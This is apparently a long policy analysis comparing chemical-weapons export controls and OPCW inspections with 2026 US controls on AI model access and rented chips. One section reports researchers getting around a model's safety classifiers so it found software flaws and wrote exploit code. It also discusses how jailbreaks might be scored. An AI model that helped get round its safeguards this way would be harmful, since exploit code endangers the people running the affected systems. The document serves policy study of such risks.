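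When a list or a catch-all requires a licence for an item, an official has to decide whether the buyer should get the item. This example is invented, including its companies and quantities. A German chemical company applies to sell 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol to a textile printer, enough for one year's work. The printer's country belongs to the Convention but not to the Australia Group.

Classification is easy because the EU list names thiodiglycol. The company applies for an individual licence, which covers one exporter and one end user and normally lasts up to two years.

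Officials next consider the **destination**. The European Union requires them to take into account treaty commitments, sanctions, foreign policy and the risk of diversion, where the goods end up with somebody else. The country in the example is under no sanctions, but several traders there have resold chemicals to a neighbour with a suspected weapons programme.

**The end user** has to be a real business that could use the product. The officer looks up the printer in company registers, finds out who owns it, and checks whether the delivery address is a factory or a rented warehouse. An American officer would also search the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive some or all American goods. In this case the factory exists and has printed cloth for 20 years.

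**Quantity** is the most useful check in this case. The printer says that it prints 6 million metres of cloth a year, using 80 grams of dye paste per metre, and that 3 percent of the paste is thiodiglycol:

6,000,000 metres × 0.08 kg × 3% = 14,400 kg, or 14.4 tonnes

The order is for 40 tonnes, which leaves 25.6 tonnes unexplained. When the officer asks about the difference, the printer replies that a second production line will double its output in the autumn, and that it wants three months' supply in reserve. Doubling the output raises the need to 28.8 tonnes, and the reserve adds 7.2. The explanation therefore accounts for 36 of the 40 tonnes, but it depends on a production line that does not exist yet.

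**The end-use statement** is the printer's signed account of what it will do with the chemical. EU law requires one for an individual licence unless the authority grants an exemption. The signature is weak evidence, since a buyer planning to make mustard gas would sign too. The details in the statement are more useful because the officer can compare them with the factory's size and later with its records.

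**Past denials** can change the outcome. The officer finds in the EU's shared records that two years ago France refused to let a company sell the same printer 35 tonnes of thiodiglycol. If Germany approved the new order, the French refusal would only have moved the sale to Germany. Export control officials call this undercutting. Australia Group participants have agreed not to approve an essentially identical sale without first consulting the government that refused the earlier one. Wassenaar's members only have to report such an approval afterwards.

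EU law also requires Germany to consult France. The EU defines an essentially identical transaction by the item's characteristics and the recipient, not by quantity, so a smaller order would not avoid the rule. If France does not reply within 10 working days, Germany may treat the sales as different. France cannot veto the licence, but if Germany approves the sale, it must explain its decision to all the other member states and the Commission. An objection from a state where the goods are stored would bind Germany, so the Netherlands could block the licence if the drums were in a Dutch warehouse. The French refusal does not expire automatically, but France must review it every three years.

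Suppose France answers that it refused because the printer would not let anyone visit the factory. The printer now agrees to a visit, and the officer approves a smaller sale.

**Conditions** let the officer approve part of the 40 tonnes instead of all or none. The licence covers 14.4 tonnes, the amount the existing line can use, in two equal deliveries. The exporter may send the second only after the printer has accounted for the first. If the new production line opens, the company can apply again.

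**Checks after delivery** test whether the statement was true. When an official visits six months later, 2.1 of the first 7.2 tonnes are still in the store, so the factory should have used 5.1 tonnes. Its records show 2 million metres of printed cloth, which would have taken 4.8 tonnes. Spills, imprecise scales or theft could explain the missing 300 kilograms, about 6 percent of the 5.1 tonnes. The official cannot tell which, but the visit has shown that most of the chemical went into cloth.

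An American officer would weigh similar facts under a different standard. BIS refuses a licence under its chemical and biological weapons catch-all if the export would make a "material contribution" to such weapons. The factors include the end use, the non-proliferation record of the importing country, any assurances from the buyer, and whether the contract already existed.

### Thiodiglycol for Iraq

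In the 1980s the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq well over 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol. Much of it came from an American manufacturer and travelled through Europe to the Jordanian port of Aqaba. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish population. Van Anraat said he had believed the chemical was for the textile industry.

A Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes in December 2005, and after appeals his sentence was sixteen and a half years. The judges found that he knew what Iraq would do with the thiodiglycol. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew of any genocidal intent.

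Each shipment had papers and a plausible civilian use, and the manufacturer dealt with the middleman, not the real customer. The total would have been much harder to explain. At the invented printer's rate, 1,000 tonnes would print more than 400 million metres of cloth, which an official could have compared with the output of Iraq's textile mills. But finding the total required adding up sales that had passed through several countries, and the governments involved were only beginning to share such information. Van Anraat was convicted some two decades after the sales began, so the purpose-based law punished him but did not protect his customers' victims.

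### Isopropanol for Syria

In February 2019, a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies of sending 168 tonnes of isopropanol to Syria without licences between 2014 and 2016. Isopropanol is a common solvent and disinfectant, and neither the Convention's schedules nor the Australia Group's list includes it. It is also an ingredient of sarin, so since 2013 the EU had required a licence to sell it to Syria at concentrations of 95 percent or more.

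The companies said they had not known about the requirement and that customs had let the shipments through. The case concerned the missing licences, and the court did not have to decide whether any of the isopropanol had gone into a weapon.

The paperwork gave the product and the destination, and the concentration was easy to establish, but nobody matched them to the rule. Hidden purposes had little to do with this failure. A rule for one ordinary product and one country is easy to miss, because the exporter and the customs officer handle the same product every week for destinations where it needs no licence. Catch-all controls are even easier to overlook, since there may be no list entry to find.

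### Do catch-all controls already cover AI models?

In their CSET article, Weinstein and Wolf argue that the American catch-all controls can cover AI models. These controls apply to any software or technology under US export law, so BIS does not have to define an AI model, choose a compute threshold or test for a capability. If a foreign company planned to pass an American model to somebody who might use it to develop a missile, BIS could tell the company that it needed a licence and then refuse to grant one.

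The United States also bars its citizens, residents and companies from supporting the development of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons anywhere in the world. "Support" includes making a shipment easier or performing any service that helps. Because the rule covers the person's activity, it applies even if the AI model involved is foreign or anyone can download it. BIS used the same authority in October 2022 to stop Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China. Two months later Congress extended the authority to cover support for foreign military, security and intelligence services. Weinstein and Wolf suggest using this authority where officials cannot write a clear technical threshold for AI.

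They acknowledge that the controls do not apply if the supplier does not know of a weapons use and has had no notice from BIS. The controls also do not cover foreigners abroad who use items outside American jurisdiction, or activity entirely within the United States that involves no foreigners.

The argument is convincing when somebody knowingly helps a weapons programme. An American consultant who trains an open-weight model for a foreign nerve agent laboratory is breaking the law, whatever the model's benchmark scores. The Convention has the same effect, because its members may not assist anyone "in any way" with a banned activity, as NACWC sets out. National laws extend the ban to individuals, so a user who develops a chemical weapon with a chatbot's help is already committing a crime in any country with such a law.

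A developer is in a different position, because it may release a general-purpose model once to millions of people whose purposes it does not know. How well a catch-all control works therefore depends on how the developer supplies the model.

### Selling a copy to a known customer

A sale of model weights to a named company is the closest case to the textile printer. The officer can check the buyer, ask for an end-use statement and look up past denials, but has no quantity to check because every buyer orders one file. A bank could truthfully state that it wants to detect fraud, but the officer would learn little from this because fraud detection is only a small part of what the model can do.

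The purpose can also change. Unlike the printer, the bank never needs to reorder, so officials get no regular chance to refuse supply. A new owner could put the weights to another use long after a two-year export licence had expired. The licence could require the bank to report any new use and to delete the weights when it no longer needs them, but a visiting official could not be sure that it had deleted every copy.

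### Serving millions of users

An online provider has a different problem with knowledge, because it can be almost certain that some of its users want help with a chemical weapon without knowing which ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service has 10 million users and one in a million wants such help. The provider should expect about ten such users, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99 percent, but the probability for any particular user is one in a million.

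Whether the provider "knows" of a weapons use therefore depends on whether the law treats the whole service or each account as the transaction. If the whole service is one transaction, nearly every popular model would need a licence, and so would spreadsheets and steel pipe, whose makers can be just as sure that some weapons programme uses them. Export officials have never read the rule that way. If each account is a separate transaction, the provider has no knowledge until a user does something suspicious.

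Unlike chemical exporters, who rarely see what a customer does with the product, AI providers can look for red flags in users' requests. Suppose that ten of a provider's ten million users are dangerous, and that a monitoring program catches 99 percent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. It would flag about ten dangerous users and 10,000 harmless ones, so a flagged user would have about a one in a thousand chance of being dangerous. That is far below the "high probability" that counts as knowledge under export rules. But exporters are also supposed to resolve every red flag before going ahead, and a provider held to that rule would have to question about 10,000 people, many of them chemists with ordinary jobs.

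The EU's global licence fits this business better than an individual licence. It lets one exporter supply a category of items to several specified end users or countries. Exporters who use it must normally run an internal compliance programme, which includes checking their customers. The EU already relies on companies to do part of the licensing officer's work, though for end users or countries that officials have approved beforehand.

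Resellers make this harder. If another company builds an app on the model, the provider may see the app's account but not the people using it, much as the American manufacturer saw a European trader but not Iraq.

### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes weights has no end user to check. American export law generally exempts published software, so the catch-all for items does not apply. The rule on supporting weapons programmes could still apply, but only if the developer knew about such a programme or BIS had warned it about one. A developer that releases a model to the general public normally has no particular recipient in mind.

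As written, European law may go further. Its definition of an export includes making software available electronically to people outside the EU, so a public upload could count as an export to everyone outside the EU. The exemption for public-domain software is part of the control list, so it is less clear how the exemption affects unlisted software. An authority can also require a licence when an unlisted item "may be intended", even in part, for chemical weapons.

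Like OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out", this wording would fit almost any capable model. To decide which releases warrant a notice, an official would have to judge what each model can do and how much it would add to the models already available. Weinstein and Wolf's approach avoids that judgement when there is a suspicious customer to investigate. A public release has no customer to investigate, so the official would have to finish testing the model's capabilities before the upload.

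## Licensing access to AI models and computing power

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter to control two AI models that customers were already using online. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing in Mondaq (2026), calls it unprecedented for the government to extend export controls to AI models and to providing access to them. Five months later, the department issued a rule on foreign companies that rent advanced chips instead of buying them. In both cases, the customer uses technology that stays in someone else's data centre.

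### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like harmful hacking. Researchers at Amazon got around them and had Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on Friday 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

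*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes the letter, under which Anthropic needed a licence before supplying the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to a company statement reproduced by Willison (2026), and took effect immediately. It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. An internet address may suggest a user's location but not their nationality, which Anthropic had no reliable way to check in real time. Kahn (2026) reported that the company disabled both models, Fable and Mythos, late that night. All users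 lost access to them, including Americans, but Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### The reasons on each side

Officials have given different reasons for the letter. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who blamed the company's reaction to concerns about Fable 5. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for this kind of assessment. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House first.

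Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave a third account in October. According to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), he said that Anthropic refused to pull back the model after the government found that its safeguards could fail, and that the company was under export controls within two hours.

Kessler's explanation is about the product's risk, while the other two are about the company's behaviour. An export licence is supposed to depend on that risk. If the company's behaviour was the real reason, the government was using the licence requirement to put pressure on a developer that had not broken any published rule on releasing models.

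Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak", meaning a limited way around the safeguards, did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. In later tests, it found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the letter restricted something buyers could get from a Chinese competitor, and it would have done badly on Wassenaar's foreign availability criterion.

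Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, and there was also a case for caution. Fable 5 runs on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. A broader bypass could have given the public some of those abilities. Anthropic said nobody had found one by 30 June, but that making any model fully resistant was probably impossible. An official who had just seen one method work had some reason to expect others.

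### Two names in place of a list entry

The letter identified the controlled items by two product names. It contained no compute threshold, test score or description of the safeguard failure that would make a model subject to control.

Naming the models made classification easy, since Anthropic knew at once which products to switch off. Evans's objection that a seller can rename a product is weaker here, because the letter went to the only company that made these models, and BIS could have sent another if Anthropic had renamed them.

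Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, but other developers could not have told from it whether a similar bypass would put their own models under control. Anthropic could not tell from it either what change would lift the controls on Fable 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it.

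This would be hard to fix with an ordinary entry for model weights. Such an entry could not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which have the same underlying model but different safeguards and customers. A control on access can account for those differences, although the first letter treated the two products alike.

Anthropic has since proposed a way to score safeguard failures, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It asks four questions about a bypass:

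- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many kinds of harmful task does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can somebody find or obtain the method?

A government could publish a score above which a provider must restrict access. The score would need regular updating, because some of the answers behind it change when a better open model appears or someone posts the method online. Developers would be writing the scale that determines when their own products are controlled, so officials would want to check it independently.

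### Trusted partners and withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The partners, named in an annex, were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to them or their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees could use it again. The controls on Fable 5 remained in place.

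Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. This was reasonable from a licensing officer's point of view, because Mythos 5 had a short list of customers whom officials could approve by name, and nobody could draw up such a list for Fable 5. Each Mythos 5 partner could also track which of its employees used the model.

Mondaq reports that on the same day, another developer besides Anthropic said it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who the partners were.

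The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the decision followed a Commerce Department review. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

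Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to major new models, quicker warnings about safeguard failures, and staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments resemble licence conditions, but they appeared in a company announcement rather than a published decision. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners at first, which may be why S&P Global called the reversal partial.

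### Whether an answer is an export

The letter cited two legal provisions. The first lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this an odd basis for an order covering foreigners of every nationality. The letter also did not specify what intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for applying this provision worldwide.

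The second provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This provision fits a new AI model better, but it doesn't settle whether letting someone use the model counts as exporting it.

When a customer in Canada sends Fable 5 a request, the weights stay in the data centre and only an answer crosses the border. If the user is a foreigner inside the United States, the government has to show a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. The user never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown says that BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if the provider transferred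 no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when the letter went out.

Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation. If a customer can train a rival model on Fable 5's answers, those answers transfer some of what makes the model valuable, and Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese companies doing this. The Harvard Law Review counters by comparing the answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rules expressly exclude object code. The comparison seems right for an ordinary user. It is less convincing for a customer who sends a huge number of questions to copy the model, but an order aimed at that customer would not need to cover everyone else.

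Just Security and Rozenshtein have both raised the possibility that individual answers are controlled technology, but the letter did not rely on this. It named the models and identified no listed item that they would help anyone make. The government probably had its strongest case for restricting Anthropic's foreign engineers who work directly with the weights, because access to the weights probably counts as a release. That would have justified restricting access for a small group of employees, but not for the public.

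American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but sanctions law has limits as a way to control access to AI models. The statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that has employees in Canada, took the dispute to court on 23 June. The company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was integral to Legion's platform. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its statutory powers.

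Legion dropped the case once access returned, so the court did not decide whether the order was lawful. Legion's lawyer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The order lasted 18 days, and Legion sued on the eleventh day. A government that lifts its orders this quickly can leave their legality undecided for a long time.

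### No interagency review

The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications. Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same review, and that the June letter did not require it. Skipping the review saves time, which is useful when a provider is already serving the model to the public. But it also meant that nobody outside Commerce had to agree that the danger justified a worldwide shutdown.

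Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. A Republican member asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Congress could let BIS keep issuing letters quickly and still require the other departments to review each letter within a fixed number of days after BIS sends it.

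### Renting 760 chips

The November rule deals with a different kind of access. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips during this period.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule on 15 November. The rule took effect when it was published four days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send listed chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in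 Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) names China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba among these countries.

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the trigger works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar TechCrunch estimate of 750 chips. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 of these chips would need about ten and a half years to reach the 10^26-operation threshold in the old entry for model weights. They could perform as many operations as Epoch AI estimates were used to train Kimi K2.5 in a little over seven months. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold for remote access notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule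 let companies export more than twice as much computing power in a low-volume order without a licence.

The threshold is less restrictive for running a finished model. Eight H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold a model of 500 billion weights stored at one byte per weight. A customer just below the limit could therefore run more than 90 copies at once, each serving many users.

BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers" that share workloads, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing chips between two connected buildings. A company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators. Those chips would be poorly suited to training one large model, which needs fast connections between them, but they could answer users' requests well.

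An older rule covers some smaller rentals. According to WilmerHale, BIS says that a licence was already necessary when a covered company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. Suppose a Chinese company rents H100s abroad:

| Chips in the data centre | Chips rented to the Chinese company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | Covered by the older rule, because the company uses 60 percent |
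| 10,000 | 600 | Below both limits |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Covered by the new rule, because the total is 15.8 million TPP |

The National Law Review reports that BIS traces its restriction on renting to October 2023 wording about chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. Many companies had not read that wording as covering rentals. BIS now wants companies that broke the older rule to report themselves.

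American policy does not rule out selling such chips directly to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to export chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200, to China case by case. It will also review licence applications under the November rule case by case.

### The customer's customer

Chip suppliers have to ask whether the data centre's customers include covered companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the centre's own checks, including who directly or indirectly owns its customers. If the centre cannot or will not answer, that is a red flag, and BIS presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves it.

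These checks can extend beyond the company renting the chips. Jones Day notes that a licence is also needed when someone uses the rented computing power to train or supply models for a covered company. Suppose a German software firm rents 1,000 H100s in Norway and uses them to serve a model to a Chinese manufacturer. The manufacturer never deals with the data centre, yet its use of the model could bring the chips under the rule. Here the control on computing power also controls access to a model, and the data centre's operator has to ask about companies it has no contract with.

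Under the rule, if a data centre starts serving covered companies above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its permission, even though the chips have not moved. Suppliers must warn buyers about this. Centres that were already providing such access had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. WilmerHale points out that data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

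One exception covers chips that only run a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products to shoppers or videos to social media users. A system that generates new content does not qualify, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. The exception depends partly on the customer's honesty, because an operator can count the chips a customer rents more easily than it can find out what the customer runs on them.

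The rule requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use and even without evidence about a particular data centre. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher in these countries. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the products, quantities and parties. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

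The legal basis of the November rule is also uncertain. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service "would not be subject to" its regulations, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the new rule. Still, the government's legal position is stronger than it was in June, because the rule applies to listed chips that somebody physically exported.

### Which parts of licensing worked

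Stopping supply worked very well. Anthropic switched off both models within hours and later switched them back on, and no customer kept a copy. No government could cut off and restore access this way to a delivered shipment of thiodiglycol or to published weights.

Recipient checks worked for known organisations but not for the public. Providers could start verifying identity, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. These checks would heavily burden millions of people who use a model for office work, and a passport does not show what its holder intends to do. The November rule is based on where a company and its parent have their headquarters, which is much easier to find out.

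Quantity checks are also useful for computing power. An inspector can compare the chips a data centre bought with the capacity it rents out, much as an official compares the thiodiglycol a textile printer bought with the cloth it produced. A model's provider can count requests, which may reveal an attempt to distil the model but would not reveal a user who needs only one dangerous answer.

The June letter's greatest weakness was that it restricted much more than the dangerous uses. A licensing officer can approve 14.4 tonnes out of 40, but Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 entirely, even for people drafting contracts. An order to block or reroute cybersecurity requests might have addressed most of the concern with much less disruption, and Anthropic's eventual solution was similar. But the government would have had to rely on the company's classifiers to enforce such an order. Reddie warns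 that this kind of control makes developers the gatekeepers of important technology, although their commercial interests may differ from the public's.

### A published entry, a statute or another letter

Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and list them in its temporary 0Y521 series, which it used in 2020 for satellite-image software. Every developer would then know where the limit was. The changes that law firms describe in the November rule do not include such an entry.

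The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority by letting it regulate remote access to controlled items, as well as their export. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and senators from both parties sponsored a Senate version. It had not become law by 18 November, and it will lapse if it isn't passed before a new Congress begins in January 2027. BIS had supported the bill, which makes it harder to argue that the agency already had this power. If Congress passes it, BIS would still have to decide which AI models are controlled items.

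Meanwhile, officials have treated the June letter as a precedent. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the arrangement. In October Michael said that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He was speaking as a vice chair of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, where he handles relations with developers. After these statements, a developer would run a considerable risk by declining to take part.

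## Checking compliance: declarations, inspections and multi-purpose plants

A licensing officer decides based on a buyer's promises, and somebody then has to check whether the buyer kept them. The OPCW does this for the chemical industry. Its Technical Secretariat collects declarations from governments and inspects some of the declared sites. By the end of August 2025 it had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

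### Declarations

The information used to check compliance comes from companies. The British national authority contacts about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. These organisations must by law answer its questions and admit OPCW inspectors. Each national authority then has until 31 March to send the OPCW its report on the past year.

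Many governments miss the deadline for declaring their past year's activities. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 governments that reported on 2025 in time, including six with nothing to declare. The figure for 2024 was 76, and another 25 reports arrived over the following twelve months. Kuwait's report for 2024 arrived on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. Lateness is poor evidence of cheating, but inspectors cannot plan visits to sites they don't know about.

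Reports that arrive on time often don't match. For 2023, governments declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold, and 567 of them showed discrepancies. The OPCW's working group on AI suggests using AI to extract data from declarations and look for anomalies, with staff making the final judgement.

### Routine inspections

How often inspectors visit depends mainly on which chemicals a site handles. The table uses 2024 figures from OPCW (2025). Its last row covers plants that make organic chemicals not listed in the schedules.

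| Type of site | Declared | Open to routine inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Years to visit all at that rate | Inspector days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 | 8 |

None of the 200 inspections recorded an uncertainty. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. They also found that three sites should not have been subject to inspection, because of errors in their declarations. The inspections therefore mostly corrected paperwork. This is consistent with an honest industry, but also with one in which a few people cheat at places the inspectors do not see.

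Inspectors took samples in only six of the 200 inspections, compared with 11 of 241 in 2015. In the other 194, they relied on records, interviews and what they could see of the equipment. When inspectors do take a sample, they can compare it on site with the OPCW's database, which held mass spectrometry data for 4,711 chemicals at the end of 2024.

### Plants that could make something else

Many chemical plants work in batches and clean their equipment between products, so the same equipment may make a pesticide in March and a drug ingredient in May. These plants are the closest thing in chemistry to a general-purpose AI model, and some of them could also make a chemical weapon. Even if none of their products is on a schedule, UK government (2016) guidance explains that their "versatile production capabilities" make them relevant to the treaty. The control depends on what a plant could make,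 regardless of what it currently makes.

The rules are in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. They cover "discrete organic chemicals", which are, roughly, identifiable carbon compounds as opposed to mixtures or polymers. A government must list every site that in the previous year made:

- more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals in total, or
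- more than 30 tonnes, in a single plant, of one such chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

The threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine because some chemical weapons contain these elements. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

Neither threshold measures how versatile a plant is. A factory that makes 5,000 tonnes of one solvent a year, and can make nothing else, has to be on the list. A flexible plant that makes only 25 tonnes of a phosphorus compound a year does not, although 25 tonnes of nerve agent would be a military stockpile. Last year's output is a proxy for what a plant could make, much as training compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, and the two proxies fail in similar ways.

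Routine inspection of plants making phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine compounds starts at 200 tonnes of one chemical. A plant whose only product is 100 tonnes of a phosphorus-based pesticide is therefore declared but receives no routine visits under this part of the treaty. Inspectors also learn little from the declaration, which gives the site's owner, address, main activities, approximate number of plants and output in broad ranges, but does not have to name any chemicals.

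The Secretariat chooses sites at random, using software that weights the draw. The treaty provides for three weights: an even geographical spread, what the Secretariat knows about the site, and proposals from member states. It also limits how many inspections a country can receive in a year at these plants and its Schedule 3 sites combined:

limit = 3 + 5% of the country's declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower

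A country with 40 sites can receive five inspections a year, and one with 340 can receive 20. A country with 1,000 sites can still receive only 20, enough to cover 2 percent of its sites. The limit keeps the burden on large industries tolerable, but it means that any given plant is least likely to be inspected in the countries with the most plants.

### Twenty-four hours on site

If the software picks a pesticide factory, the government gets at least 120 hours' notice, and the visit lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors concentrate on the plants that made the declared chemicals. They can see the rest of the site, or the company's records, only as far as the government agrees, and the government may restrict what they see even in the declared plants.

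At multi-purpose plants, inspectors aim in particular to verify that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. They may take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals, and the OPCW's briefing guidelines for these plants mention analysing waste for the same purpose. The treaty uses a plant's potential to decide where inspectors should go, but once there they check what the plant is actually doing. They do not try to prove that it could never make sarin, because that would often be false.

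This division of labour is the regime's most useful idea for designing AI controls, because it lets officials act on a general capability without having to show that the capability is absent. However, it works only if misuse lasts long enough, or leaves enough residue, for someone to find it.

### How many inspections are enough

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 in each of the first two years of the pandemic and recovered only to 200 by 2024. In November 2025, members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025).

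India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) urges the Secretariat to return to 241 inspections a year. In an earlier statement, India regretted the lower figure for 2026 and argued that the organisation could afford 241 without a larger budget. Members have also disagreed for years about which plants to inspect. Western governments have tended to favour multi-purpose plants, while several developing countries have answered that the treaty ranks chemicals by risk and puts unscheduled ones last.

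The difference between 210 and 241 visits matters less than the size of the industry. The versatile plants received 137 visits in 2024. If all 31 extra visits went to them, the share visited in a year would rise from 3.1 to 3.8 percent.

### Sites that nobody declares

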